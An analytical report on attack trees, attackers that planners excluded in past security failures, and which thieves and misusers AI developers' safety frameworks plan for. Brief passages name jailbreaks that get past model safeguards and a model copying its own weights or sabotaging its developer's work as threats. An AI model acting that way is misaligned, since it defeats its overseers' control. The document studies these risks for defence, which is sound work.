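Suppose someone starts selling a tool that lets a novice disable the alarm for $500. Path C then costs $2,500 and needs no expert, so the novice can read the file. The verdict changes even though the building hasn't, so a company that reviews its security only when it changes the locks or moves the safe will miss the new risk. An AI model could be such a tool, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) points to reports of attackers already using AI to make up for missing expertise.

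The first verdict may have been wrong even before the tool existed. If the novice can hire an expert to disable the alarm for $5,000, Path C costs $7,000 and is within the budget. The analyst treated skill as something the attacker either has or lacks, but the attacker may be able to buy it. O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, a textbook passage on attack trees, bases its cost figures on an attacker who hires other people for each task, and notes that the costs might look very different for a skilled attacker who works alone.

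Hiring isn't always realistic. A novice may not know any burglars, and a burglar may refuse to work for a stranger or may keep the file and demand more money. The analyst has to judge which steps this attacker could pay someone else to do. That judgement affects how dangerous the tool appears. If the novice can't hire anyone, the tool makes an impossible attack possible, whereas if they can, it saves them $4,500 on an attack they could already afford.

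A strict skill limit can also remove an attacker's best option. Pieters, Hadžiosmanović and colleagues, in *TRESPASS*, compare such a limit with a formula in which the chance of success falls gradually as a step gets harder:

*P* = e^(β − δ) / (1 + e^(β − δ))

β is the attacker's skill and δ is the step's difficulty, so the chance of success is 0.5 when the two are equal. In the paper's example, one path requires the attacker to complete two steps, both within their skill, with chances of 0.5 and 0.62. Another path, cracking a password, is slightly beyond their skill. Under a strict skill limit, only the first path remains. Under the formula, the first path has a 0.5 × 0.62 = 0.31 chance of success, lower than the password attack's 0.38. A novice who can disable the office alarm one time in ten, and can walk away after each failure, should probably stay in the analysis.

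These corrections deal only with paths that the analyst has listed. Suppose the company also throws drafts of the file into a recycling bin on the street, where anyone can read them for free, but nobody thought of the bin. Revising every price in the table, or replacing the novice with an intelligence service, won't reveal that path. Because the calculation takes the minimum over the listed paths, leaving out an alternative can only make the system look more expensive to attack than it is. Leaving out a necessary step has the opposite effect. If Path C also requires a key that the analyst forgot, the office is safer than the analyst calculated.

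### Missing branches and disagreement between analysts

To find missing branches, Schneier advises analysts to give the tree to someone else, who adds any attacks they can think of, and to repeat this, possibly for several months. He concedes that they may still miss an attack.

In *Using attack-defense trees to analyze threats and countermeasures in an ATM*, Fraile, Ford and colleagues describe building a tree of attacks and defences for a single cash machine at a petrol station. The work took two security specialists from industry and two academics six days. One sub-branch, about connecting a rogue device to the machine, covered 900 different attacks. An early draft made physical and software attacks joint steps, which required criminals to use explosives and malware at the same time. The team noticed this only after writing out the complete attacks.

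Fraile and colleagues checked their tree for gaps by comparing it with a classification of known cash-machine crimes. Such a comparison can reveal known attacks the team forgot, but it is much less likely to reveal attacks that haven't been invented yet. Fraile and colleagues note that criminals constantly invent new ones.

One member of the team estimated the likelihood of each basic step, and the others checked the estimates. For card skimming, in which criminals copy customers' cards with a device on the machine, they put the chance of installing the device at 0.85 and the chance of then cloning a card at 1. Two defences had chances of 0.2 and 0.6 of stopping the attack, so the chance that both failed was 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. The attack's overall chance of success was therefore 0.85 × 1 × 0.32 = 0.272, close to the 0.3 that the team had estimated from industry data. This agreement is weaker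 evidence than it looks, because the team's procedure was to revise the tree or its numbers whenever the two figures differed too much. It is also little evidence that the method is accurate for attacks that have no historical record.

*SynAT* (2026), a program that builds attack trees from online discussions, offers some evidence that even a professional collection of attacks can have large gaps. Security analysts at Huawei reviewed 121 of its trees and accepted 102. Of the 19 they rejected, 13 described attacks already in the company's knowledge base and six were hard to understand. This suggests that the knowledge base lacked many attacks that people had discussed in public, although it doesn't show how many of them would have worked against Huawei's products.

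There is less direct evidence about how much analysts disagree. Sonderen (2019), in *A Manual for Attack Trees*, a master's thesis written with a Dutch technology company, reports that designers rely heavily on personal experience and that their trees vary significantly as a result. The choice of method also affects which threats people find. *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting* reports an experiment in which practitioners at their workplaces tended to identify more threats with attack trees than with misuse cases (descriptions of how someone might abuse a system's functions). However, they found more threats from the early stages of development with misuse cases. A team that used only attack trees could therefore miss some of these early-stage threats.

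Schiele and Gadyatskaya (2025), in *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability*, studied whether people with little technical training accept attack-defense trees, but their acceptance doesn't show that the trees are complete. *Attribute Evaluation on Attack Trees with Incomplete Information* (2018) deals with missing values, but only for steps already in the tree.

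Software can generate an attack tree and prove that it contains every attack possible within a formal description of the system. *Automated generation of attack trees with optimal shape and labelling* (2023) describes the usual procedure, in which an analyst specifies the system, a program searches the specification exhaustively for attacks, and another program arranges them as a tree. This removes oversights in the search, but the search can't find attacks that depend on something the analyst left out of the specification, such as a recycling bin outside the office's front door.

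### Attack models for AI misuse

Researchers who study AI misuse face the same problems with less data. To estimate a model's uplift, they divide an attack into steps and judge how much the model would help with each. Most of this work concerns cyberattacks, for which there are decades of incident reports. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that biological attacks have no comparable database, so estimates for them rely much more on experts reasoning about events that have never happened.

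Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's approach in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They argue that the main danger is that AI could make steps that used to be slow, expensive or highly skilled much faster, cheaper or easier. The $500 tool has this effect on Path C. They examined more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, recorded by Google's threat intelligence staff, and chose seven typical attacks, including phishing, malware such as ransomware, and exploiting unreported software flaws. Each attack has up to seven phases, from gathering information about the target to carrying out the final aim, such as stealing data.

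The choice of these seven depends on which attackers Google can see. The records include how known hacking groups from more than 20 countries used Gemini, Google's AI model. A group that ran a different model on its own computers could easily be missing. Rodriguez and colleagues also favoured attacks that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. These priorities are sensible, but an attack that nobody has tried because it was too difficult scores badly for frequency.

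To find the expensive phases, the researchers asked ten Google security experts to estimate what it would take to repeat 13 major attacks, including the Stuxnet sabotage of 2010 and the WannaCry ransomware outbreak of 2017. The experts assumed that a Google security specialist of median skill would do the work without AI. They estimated the working days and direct expenses for each phase, and the researchers converted the days into dollars using a salary of $500,000. Any phase that made up at least 10 percent of the total cost counted as a bottleneck. Preparing the attack software averaged about 36 percent of the total, more than any other phase, and gathering information averaged about 19 percent.

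Two experts estimated each of seven attacks. Only one estimated each of the other six, though a second expert then commented on those. A single case could greatly change an average. The phase in which attackers carry out their final aim cost $525,000 on average, but $16,500 without the 2020 SolarWinds espionage operation.

Imagining the same specialist carrying out every attack makes the attacks easier to compare, but it is a poor guide to what stops a beginner. Installing the attack software on the victim's computer averaged only about 3 percent of the total, presumably because a Google specialist can do it quickly. A beginner might fail at that phase however many days they spent on it, and an AI model that helped them through it would then matter a great deal. The 10 percent rule would usually leave such a phase off the list of bottlenecks, which Rodriguez and colleagues used to choose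 their tests of AI models. An early 2025 version of Gemini solved 11 of their 50 hacking challenges, a result now mainly of historical interest.

The research organisation SaferAI tries to estimate harm in dollars. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, considered attack trees and rejected them. A detailed tree describes one computer network, which may not be typical, and there are few data about particular networks. The number of estimates that experts would have to supply could also be impossibly large. They instead modelled nine attack scenarios, each with a single sequence of necessary steps, and calculated:

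expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose, using invented figures, that 50 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 2 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $100,000. The expected harm is $2 million a year. If AI doubles the number of groups and raises the chance of success to 3 percent, the expected harm triples to $6 million a year.

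The attacker's chance of success is the product of the chances for each step, given that the previous step succeeded. A step may involve several techniques. If the attacker needs all of them, Murray and colleagues multiply their chances. If the attacker can try two independent techniques and needs only one to work, the chance is P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B), so techniques with chances of 0.3 and 0.4 give 0.58. Murray and colleagues treat cases in which the attacker can attempt only one technique separately, because the chance would then be 0.4 at best.

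The nine scenarios range from amateurs who send phishing emails to a top state agency that steals secrets. Murray and colleagues apply RAND's classes to attackers instead of operations, so an OC3 attacker carries out at most OC3 operations. They also assume that attackers can use all of the AI model's capabilities, either by getting around its safeguards or by using a modified model that anyone can download. The estimates therefore don't measure the effect of a developer's safeguards.

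The researchers estimated the level of harm without AI mostly from published reports and case studies, and one expert reviewed each scenario. These sources are patchy because attackers rarely describe their failures and victims often keep quiet. To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers asked experts to imagine a model that could solve hacking problems from two public test sets up to a certain difficulty, and to judge how it would change each factor. Of the 43 experts they approached, nine took part. These nine covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies by OC3 attackers, which alone required 50 sets of estimates from each person.

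For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts. When they tested it on the ransomware scenario, its probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. The formula multiplies these factors, so the resulting estimates of how much AI increased total harm could differ more than tenfold. The human experts' answers were not a fully reliable benchmark either. Some experts gave narrow ranges even when their answers were far from everyone else's, and one predicted a value three times lower than the figure for a world without AI.

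In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available in October 2025 increased the expected harm. In the other two, espionage by OC5 attackers and ransomware attacks on large companies, they appeared to reduce it. Murray and colleagues attribute these apparent reductions partly to the simulated experts' belief that current AI tools would hinder attackers, and partly to the narrow ranges those experts gave, which cut off the high end of the original estimates. In the models, AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes such results as useful for finding the steps where defences matter most and for informing risk thresholds. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now.

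Before estimating anything, they dropped combinations of attacker and target that they considered unrealistic, such as OC1 amateurs attacking critical infrastructure, to keep the number of scenarios manageable. This is like deleting Path C because a novice can't disable the alarm, and the same kind of tool could make the dropped combinations realistic. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* argues that the traditional link between an attacker's sophistication and the complexity of the attack no longer holds when AI can supply expertise instantly.

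Two pairs of scenarios do test whether AI lets attackers take on larger targets, but the attacker's class stays the same within each pair. For example, OC4 attackers move from a small infrastructure site to a large one. Adding amateurs back would not be simple, because if none currently attacks a uranium plant, the number of attackers without AI is zero, and multiplying zero by any uplift still gives zero. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this problem. An analyst would instead have to guess the number of new attackers directly, with no past attacks to base it on, and the estimated harm would be proportional to that guess.

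## Security failures by attackers who had been discounted

Murray and colleagues excluded amateur attacks on critical infrastructure from their model of AI-assisted cyberattacks because the combination of attacker and target seemed unrealistic. Planners in other fields made similar choices long before AI, and some of the attackers they left out later succeeded. Six well-documented cases involve a cipher, bank cards, a uranium store, mobile phones, an airliner and the hacking group Lapsus$. The cipher is the only case in which a document from before the failure shows that planners considered the attacker and dismissed the danger. The attackers in the other five are better described as overlooked, because the evidence of what the planners thought dates from after the failures.

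### A cost estimate that aged

In the mid-1970s the US National Bureau of Standards was preparing to adopt the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher for federal agencies' unclassified data. An attacker can break DES by trying keys until one works. Its 56-bit key has 2^56, or about 7.2 × 10^16, possible values, and the Bureau's own equipment would have needed about 17,000 years to try them all. But a thousand machines that split the keys between them would finish a thousand times sooner, so the cipher's security depended on how many machines an attacker could afford.

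In August 1976 the Bureau invited 20 specialists to a workshop to estimate what a key-search machine would cost. *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology* (Meissner, 1976) records the argument. Whitfield Diffie of Stanford presented a design that he and Martin Hellman had developed. They thought a $20 million machine with a million chips could try every key in 20 hours. Finding a key would cost about $5,000, and perhaps only $50 within ten years. Diffie was mainly worried about the National Security Agency, which had the means to build such a machine.

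Other participants thought this too optimistic. One objection was that a $10 chip would take 40 microseconds to test a key, while the design allowed one microsecond. They estimated that a million-chip machine would cost $72 million and be completed in 1990, with a 10 to 20 percent chance of success. The cheapest new machine they priced would have cost $1.6 million and taken 4.6 years to try every key. The workshop concluded that a one-day search would cost several tens of millions of dollars and would not be possible before 1990. It thus dismissed fast key searches by any attacker for 14 years, and for longer by attackers without a large budget.

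Diffie and Hellman wanted a key of 128 to 256 bits. A participant from the chip maker Motorola warned that a longer key might delay production by one or two years. The Bureau kept 56 bits and stated in its draft standard that DES would protect data beyond the normal life of the equipment that used it.

The price of a search then fell. *Efficient DES Key Search* (Wiener, 1994) sets out a detailed design for a $1 million machine that would find a key in 3.5 hours on average. Four years later the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, built a machine in less than a year for under $250,000. It tested 88 billion keys a second and solved a public challenge in 56 hours. The group was somewhat lucky to find the key after testing only about a quarter of the possible keys. A full search would have taken nine and a half days.

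Doubling the number of chips halves the time, so scaling each of the four machines to a full search in one day makes them comparable. The dollar figures are not adjusted for inflation.

| Machine | Cost | Time to try every key | Cost scaled to one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffie and Hellman's design, 1976 | $20 million | 20 hours | $17 million |
| Workshop's million-chip design, 1976 | $72 million | 20 hours | $59 million |
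| Wiener's design, 1994 | $1 million | 7 hours | $0.3 million |
| EFF's working machine, 1998 | Under $250,000 | 9.5 days | $2.4 million |

The workshop's forecast covered only the years before 1990, so none of this contradicts it. The mistake was to keep relying on the forecast after that. Diffie (1998) expected people to keep using DES for decades, whatever anyone proved about its weakness, because they had invested so much in equipment.

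A 1976 test against an attacker with $250,000 would rightly have ended in a pass. But the Bureau needed to repeat the calculation as prices fell, and the workshop had provided the figures to do so. Henry McDonald of Bell Laboratories described a $4 million machine that could be ready in 1979 and would take about nine years to try every key. He added that processors were improving roughly tenfold every four years. If that trend had continued until 1998, a $250,000 machine would have needed about a day. The machine actually built was ten times slower, but even from this rough estimate the Bureau could have seen that small groups would not stay harmless for long. John Gilmore, who led the project, said in a release from the publisher O'Reilly that if a civil liberties group could build such a machine, practically anyone could.

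### Skill mistaken for danger

Banks use encryption to protect customers' cash machine PINs. The designers of these systems planned for technically sophisticated attackers who would try to break the encryption, and overlooked thieves who knew nothing about ciphers. Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, a 1993 survey of failures in retail banking systems, found that this threat model was wrong. Most frauds resulted from mistakes in building and managing the systems.

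Anderson gave two examples in slides for a later talk, *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail* (2015). Some banks printed the full account number on receipts, which helped thieves who had watched the customer enter a PIN. Others stored the encrypted PIN on the card without tying it to the account number. Even if the encryption was sound, the check then failed to establish whose account the PIN belonged to.

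A bank that hired cryptographers to attack its cipher would probably have missed the receipts. In attack-tree terms, the banks had blocked a difficult path and left an easy one open. Like the lock-picker hired to test a bank vault, the cryptographers were no substitute for a simpler attacker, despite their greater skill. The bank needed testers with no special training whose task was to take money from someone else's account by any route.

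Anderson's evidence is biased, though probably not by much. He was an expert witness when 2,000 people sued 13 banks for £2 million in refunds, and such lawsuits reveal only the frauds that customers notice. But customers usually notice when their money disappears, whether the thief broke a cipher or copied a number from a receipt. Thefts from the banks' own funds are more likely to be missing from his evidence.

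The Y-12 complex in Tennessee, which processes and stores uranium for American nuclear weapons, made a similar mistake. It planned to spend about $150 million on security in 2012, and had well-equipped guards, physical fortifications, armoured vehicles and tactical response teams. These defences suit an armed assault by people who want the uranium. *Security Snafu* (Liang, 2012) reported that early on 28 July 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other antiwar activists cut through three fences and defaced the building that holds the highly enriched uranium.

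The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) describes how the activists got so far. Their approach set off several alarms. One guard silenced an alarm without looking outside. Another checked the area with a movable camera, which the rules did not allow for this purpose, and missed the intruders although they appeared in the picture. A fixed camera covering the area had been out of order for about six months. Guards who heard the activists hammering on the wall assumed they were maintenance workers. The first guard to drive to the scene noticed the activists only when they walked up to his vehicle and surrendered.

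Earlier assessments had been reassuring. Federal officials rated the site highly, relying on reports that drew on the contractors' self-assessments. In May 2012 government assessors found a high probability that the systems would detect an intruder, but they looked only at the alarms. That finding may well have been right, since the alarms did go off. Staff who tested the security equipment checked only whether it sent a signal, not whether all its functions worked. An unannounced exercise in which three people cut the outer fence would have tested the alarms, cameras and guards together, and would probably have exposed most of these problems in one night.

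A security exercise has to surprise the guards it tests. In a follow-up review, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General reported that an inspector found the guards' written test in a patrol vehicle the day before they were due to take it. Guards who had seen the questions could pass without knowing how to respond to a real intrusion.

The activists' success suggests that a more dangerous group could have reached the same wall. It does not show that the activists could have stolen uranium, because they wanted to protest and never entered the building. POGO's *Guard Scapegoated in Y-12 Security Debacle* criticizes the authorities for blaming one guard, the man who had detained the activists. Firing him did not fix the broken camera or end the habit of treating unexplained noise as maintenance.

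### Access mistaken for trust

The designers of GSM, the second generation of mobile phones, wanted calls to be as secure as calls on a wired line, according to *GSM Security*, a textbook chapter. They planned for people who might listen to the radio signal or make calls at someone else's expense, but overlooked attackers who had their own base stations. A GSM network therefore checks the identity of each phone, but the phone does not check the network's.

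By May 1997, false base stations were on the market. Suraev (2015) describes a device from the German company Rohde & Schwarz that could act as a full base station, forward a subscriber's calls to the real network and intercept them on the way. A tester with similar equipment would have found the weakness quickly, because the phone could not tell a false network from the real one. 3GPP, the body that writes mobile phone standards, changed the design for the third generation specifically to defeat false base stations.

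The GSM designers may have thought base stations were too expensive for an attacker, in which case they also relied on a cost estimate that became outdated. But the comparison with wired phones alone could have led them to miss the problem, since a wired phone rarely has to check whose network it has joined.

Airline regulators trusted pilots in much the same way. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, they required cockpit doors that could resist small-arms fire and grenade shrapnel, to keep out hijackers in the cabin. According to the *Final Report* (2016) of the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, they did not fully consider a threat from inside the cockpit, either when they first wrote the rules or when they refined them to deal with sudden decompression and pilots who fall ill. They also regarded terrorism as a greater danger than pilot suicide. That ranking suggests that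 someone had given pilot suicide some thought, but the investigators described it only after the event.

Earlier crashes had been warnings. In 1982 a Japan Airlines captain with schizophrenia forced his aircraft into the sea just short of the runway. In 1994 a Royal Air Maroc captain deliberately flew into the ground, and his co-pilot could not stop him. In 1999 an EgyptAir relief co-pilot, alone in the cockpit, put his aircraft into a dive for reasons that investigators could not determine. The captain was able to get back to the controls and try to recover.

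On 24 March 2015, the captain of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit. Half a minute later the co-pilot, who had a severe mental illness, set the autopilot to descend and kept the door locked. People outside used the buzzer and interphone and then struck the door, which held as its designers intended. About ten minutes after the descent began, the aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

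The co-pilot had a valid medical certificate, but the system relied on pilots to report any decline in their health between examinations. Two weeks before the crash, a doctor had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment. Neither the co-pilot nor his doctors told the aviation authorities. The BEA suggests that he probably feared losing his licence, and that German rules left doctors unsure when they could break confidentiality.

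Regulators could have tested this exclusion in a parked aircraft, with one pilot inside the cockpit and the other trying to get in against the first one's wishes. The pilot outside would have failed, but it is less clear that regulators would have changed the door. The BEA considered fingerprint locks, a key for the pilot leaving the cockpit, and a door placed behind the toilet so that pilots would not need to leave the secure area. It concluded that each option would weaken security against outsiders or add cost for little or no security benefit, and it recommended no change to the door's design.

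Three days after the crash, European regulators instead advised airlines to keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. The second person may discourage a suicidal pilot and can open the door. But having a co-pilot beside the captain did not prevent the Royal Air Maroc crash, and the rule also lets another possible attacker into the cockpit. Every arrangement for cockpit access requires regulators to choose someone to trust.

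### Persistence left out of account

Lapsus$ had eight to ten known members, mainly in Britain and Brazil, and several were teenagers. In 2021 and 2022 the group attacked dozens of well-known companies and government agencies, stealing data and demanding money, though some attacks were apparently just for attention. *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and industry experts, contrasts the group with the well-resourced state hackers and ransomware gangs that get most of the headlines. One researcher told the panel that people in the field commonly give too little priority to threats from juveniles.

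Some companies also left their suppliers out of their risk planning, even though suppliers that ran services such as customer support had access to sensitive systems. Lapsus$ and similar groups attacked these suppliers to reach the companies. They bought stolen passwords, deceived or bribed employees, and took over phone numbers to receive login codes sent by text message. Lapsus$ did not use the previously unknown software flaws that security teams associate with advanced attackers.

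The Cyber Safety Review Board found that unskilled people could use criminal markets to start an attack for a few thousand dollars. It also heard of phone-shop employees who would help take over a phone number for as little as $500 to $1,000. An outsider with an OC2 budget could therefore buy the insider access that RAND places in OC3.

When attacks are cheap, attackers can also afford many attempts, and small chances of success add up, as they do for the state operations that RAND counted. If a group tries enough companies and does not care which one it gets into, it will probably succeed somewhere, even if it would probably fail at any given company. A company that models threats only to itself can easily miss this.

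The first arrests did not stop Lapsus$ either. On 24 March 2022 London police announced the arrest of seven people, whom news reports described as teenagers. Five days later the group declared itself "back from vacation" and posted stolen data, and its attacks continued until September. The FBI thinks that arrests eventually reduced its activity. Young offenders often face lighter penalties, so the threat of punishment may do little to discourage them. Fear of being caught also did not deter the Y-12 activists, who surrendered to a guard, or the Germanwings co-pilot, who intended to die. Planners who rely on that fear leave such attackers out without discussing their skill or money.

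A red team imitating Lapsus$ would need a few thousand dollars, several weeks, permission to deceive employees and approach suppliers, and the right to try again after each failure. A one-day attempt on the company's own network would have shown little. The real attacks came close to the fuller test, because Lapsus$ and similar groups used much the same methods against prepared and unprepared organisations. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that organisations with several layers of mature defences and practised response plans either repelled the attacks or recovered quickly. Some had set up a separate communication channel in advance, so the intruders could not follow the response. These organisations may also have been better run in other ways, so preparation for this kind of attacker may not explain the whole difference.

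### How often exclusions fail

The six cases show how planners can be wrong to exclude an attacker, but not how often they are. Inquiries follow failures, so nobody investigates a company that ignored teenage hackers and never encountered any. Six failures would be a rate of 50 percent if planners had made 12 exclusions and 0.05 percent if they had made 12,000, but the published cases would be the same.

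Decisions to exclude an attacker seldom leave a record when they prove sound, but the inquiries contain a few traces. The BEA lists an earlier incident in which a captain became severely disturbed during a flight and left the cockpit. He tried to get back in with his code, but passengers restrained him and the first officer landed safely in Amarillo, Texas. The incident suggests that a secure door can help when a dangerous pilot is outside the cockpit. Nobody can count the hijackers such doors deterred. The DES exclusion also held for years before a small group could afford a search, so whether it counts as a failure depends on the period considered.

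Some failures are also missing from the record. Anderson noted that designers of cryptographic systems learn little from failures because their main users, government agencies, keep their mistakes secret. The Cyber Safety Review Board chose organisations that had already disclosed an attack, and some of those refused to take part. The BEA had difficulty collecting data on pilots who become incapacitated in flight, partly because people are reluctant to report such events. Missing failures make exclusions look safer than they are, while missing successes have the opposite effect. These sources provide no good way to tell which gap is larger.

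A fair estimate would also need to cover the attackers whom planners did include, because they succeed too. If excluded attackers break in no more often than included ones, a longer list of attackers will not help much. At Y-12, for example, the main failure may have been that the defences did not work against anyone. The fences, alarms and guards were supposed to detect any intruder, including the nun who broke in, and a silenced alarm would have helped a trained saboteur at least as much.

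In hindsight, the attacker who succeeded also looks like the obvious one. The 1976 workshop assessed several routes to a key-search machine, including one that would have used superconducting components and cost $50 million, with an estimated 10 percent chance of success by 1990. EFF succeeded with more ordinary technology. A planner in 1976 had to weigh all these routes without knowing which would matter, and preparing for every one would have taken money and time.

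It can also be reasonable to exclude a type of attacker, even if such an attacker later causes a disaster. In the Germanwings crash, the co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. The crash investigators still thought it more important to keep attackers in the cabin away from the controls. They may be mistaken, but the crash alone cannot prove it, because that would require an estimate of how many people locked cockpit doors save.

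Researchers could directly measure how often excluded attackers succeed by collecting threat models written in a particular year, listing every attacker the planners left out, and checking ten years later which of them had succeeded. The study would have to be large. Even if none of 60 independent exclusions had failed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 5 percent, because at that rate there would be no failures nearly one time in 20 (0.95^60 is about 0.046). The study would also miss any failures that victims didn't notice or report.

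## Which attackers AI developers and regulators plan for

AI developers already publish some of the threat models that such a study would need. Many developers have safety frameworks, documents that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and how they will protect a model that has them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies had followed by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI.

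The best-known developer frameworks are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The European Union's counterpart is the safety and security chapter of its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Developers can sign the code to show they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, and all three companies have signed.

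### Thieves and misusers

These documents deal with two kinds of attacker. A thief steals a copy of the model's weights, and a misuser opens an account and tries to get harmful help from the model as the developer offers it. A developer can reasonably plan for different people in each case, because a thief has to get into the company's systems, while a misuser needs little more than an email address.

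Attackers left out of a developer's security standard can still misuse its models. Anthropic's main security standard in 2025 excluded state hackers who target the company, but Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes criminals, politically motivated individuals and suspected state-sponsored groups using its Claude models in cyberattacks.

Companies revise their frameworks often, so the table gives the date of each edition.

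| Document | Thieves covered | Thieves left out | Misusers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Opportunistic thieves; for more dangerous models, states and malicious staff, but only as a recommendation to the industry | Rival developers, if a credible safety regime binds them | People with basic technical training, well-funded teams, and users backed by leading states |
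| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | No list by type | None by name | Novices with basic technical training, then experts |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) | Those that RAND's SL2, SL3 or SL4 should stop, depending on the model's abilities | At SL2, insiders and well-resourced groups | Actors with low to medium resources |
| EU code (July 2025) | Non-state outsiders, insiders, and any others the developer expects | None by name, but states count only if the developer expects them | Malicious actors in general |

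The companies largely agree about misusers. For biological and chemical weapons, all three start with someone with modest resources or basic training, much like the novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case. OpenAI's higher threshold concerns experts who want to create a new kind of threat. Anthropic's higher threshold concerns a team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading universities. A model crosses it if it can replace a specialist the team would otherwise have to recruit from a few hundred people worldwide.

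OpenAI compares the model's help with that of the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic, at this threshold, compares it with that of the best AI models of 2023. Fixing the date matters because a developer that compared each model only with its predecessor might never find a large increase, even if small increases added up to an enormous one over several years.

Assumptions about who will misuse a model also affect which safeguards a developer builds. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that biosecurity experts expected most of the danger to come from help with long projects that need repeated conversations. Anthropic's filters at first covered only biological weapons, and the company concentrated on preventing universal jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests that reliably get past the safeguards, rather than on blocking single facts that anyone can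 look up. This design is suited to stopping a beginner who needs help at every stage, but it may do less against a specialist who is stuck on one step and needs only one good answer.

Contractors who gave feedback on Anthropic's models fit neither list. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the company's bioweapon filters did not run on the platforms it used to collect this feedback. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors' screening could not have stopped even "CB-1 threat actors", apparently the less capable of its two groups of weapon-makers. These figures measure access and do not establish that anyone misused it. The policy discusses misuse through the company's products and theft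 of the weights, and a contractor on a feedback platform was doing neither.

There is much less agreement about which thieves to plan for. Google DeepMind recommends SL2 for models that could help with weapons, and SL3 or SL4 for models that could speed up or automate AI research. A company that adopts SL2 for a model that could help with weapons also adopts RAND's exclusion of insiders. In the February 2025 edition of its framework, Google DeepMind reasoned that actors with few resources were unlikely to steal the weights. That is probably true, but these actors could still download a copy that a more capable thief had published.

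The EU code requires each developer to state which attackers its security should withstand, and insiders must be among them, but lets the developer decide how capable an insider to plan for. It counts the model itself as a possible insider, which might copy its own weights or sabotage the company's work. The code exempts a model from these security duties if someone else has already released a more capable model for anyone to download, since a thief would then gain little by stealing the weaker one.

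OpenAI requires its staff to model threats to the weights but does not list the attackers by type. This avoids a misleading list, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a given theft would count as a failure of the standard or as an attack it was never meant to stop.

### The insider footnote

Anthropic's lists were more specific, so a change to them in May 2025 was easy to see. The company groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Half of the standard dealt with misuse, and the other half required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

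In the first edition of the policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised some defence against state-level attackers at ASL-3. By March 2025 the standard covered theft by politically motivated hackers, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that attack many targets with broad techniques. It excluded about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that could build new attacks from unreported software flaws, as well as state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. Anthropic's reason was that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these groups' ability to do harm.

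A footnote to the word "employees" limited what the ASL-3 standard required. In the March 2025 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic committed to mitigating "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May, it changed the commitment to mitigating "basic insider risk" and excluded both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised ones. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3.

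The new footnote defined the two kinds of insider by access alone. A "basic" insider has no access to systems that process model weights, while a "sophisticated" one has lasting access or can request it for a limited time. An engineer with no hacking skills therefore counts as sophisticated if they can request temporary access, and an expert hacker in another department may count as basic. The "sophisticated" category includes ordinary technical staff, but Anthropic did not publish how many.

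The main text of both editions already excluded states that target the company by compromising an insider. The important addition to the exclusion was employees with access to the weights who act alone or for a criminal gang.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. For weapons, it worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which it thought was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft. It thought the relatively few employees who might be able to steal the model did not significantly affect the risk. ASL-3 also applied to models that could do the work of a junior AI researcher. For those, the company worried mainly that the model itself would sabotage its work, which could happen without theft.

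The argument about weapons is partly right, because anyone can look for a jailbreak and one can spread to every customer in a day, whereas only certain employees can reach the weights. But it is based on how many people could steal the model, when the danger depends on how many end up with it. One employee who published the weights would give everyone who wanted the model a copy without safeguards, and Anthropic could not withdraw or patch those copies as it can patch a jailbreak.

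The risk of theft also depends on how many employees have access. As an invented example, if each person with access had a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one theft that year would be about 2 percent with 200 people (1 − 0.9999^200) and about 9.5 percent with 1,000. Outsiders do not know how many people have access, so they cannot judge whether "relatively few" is reassuring.

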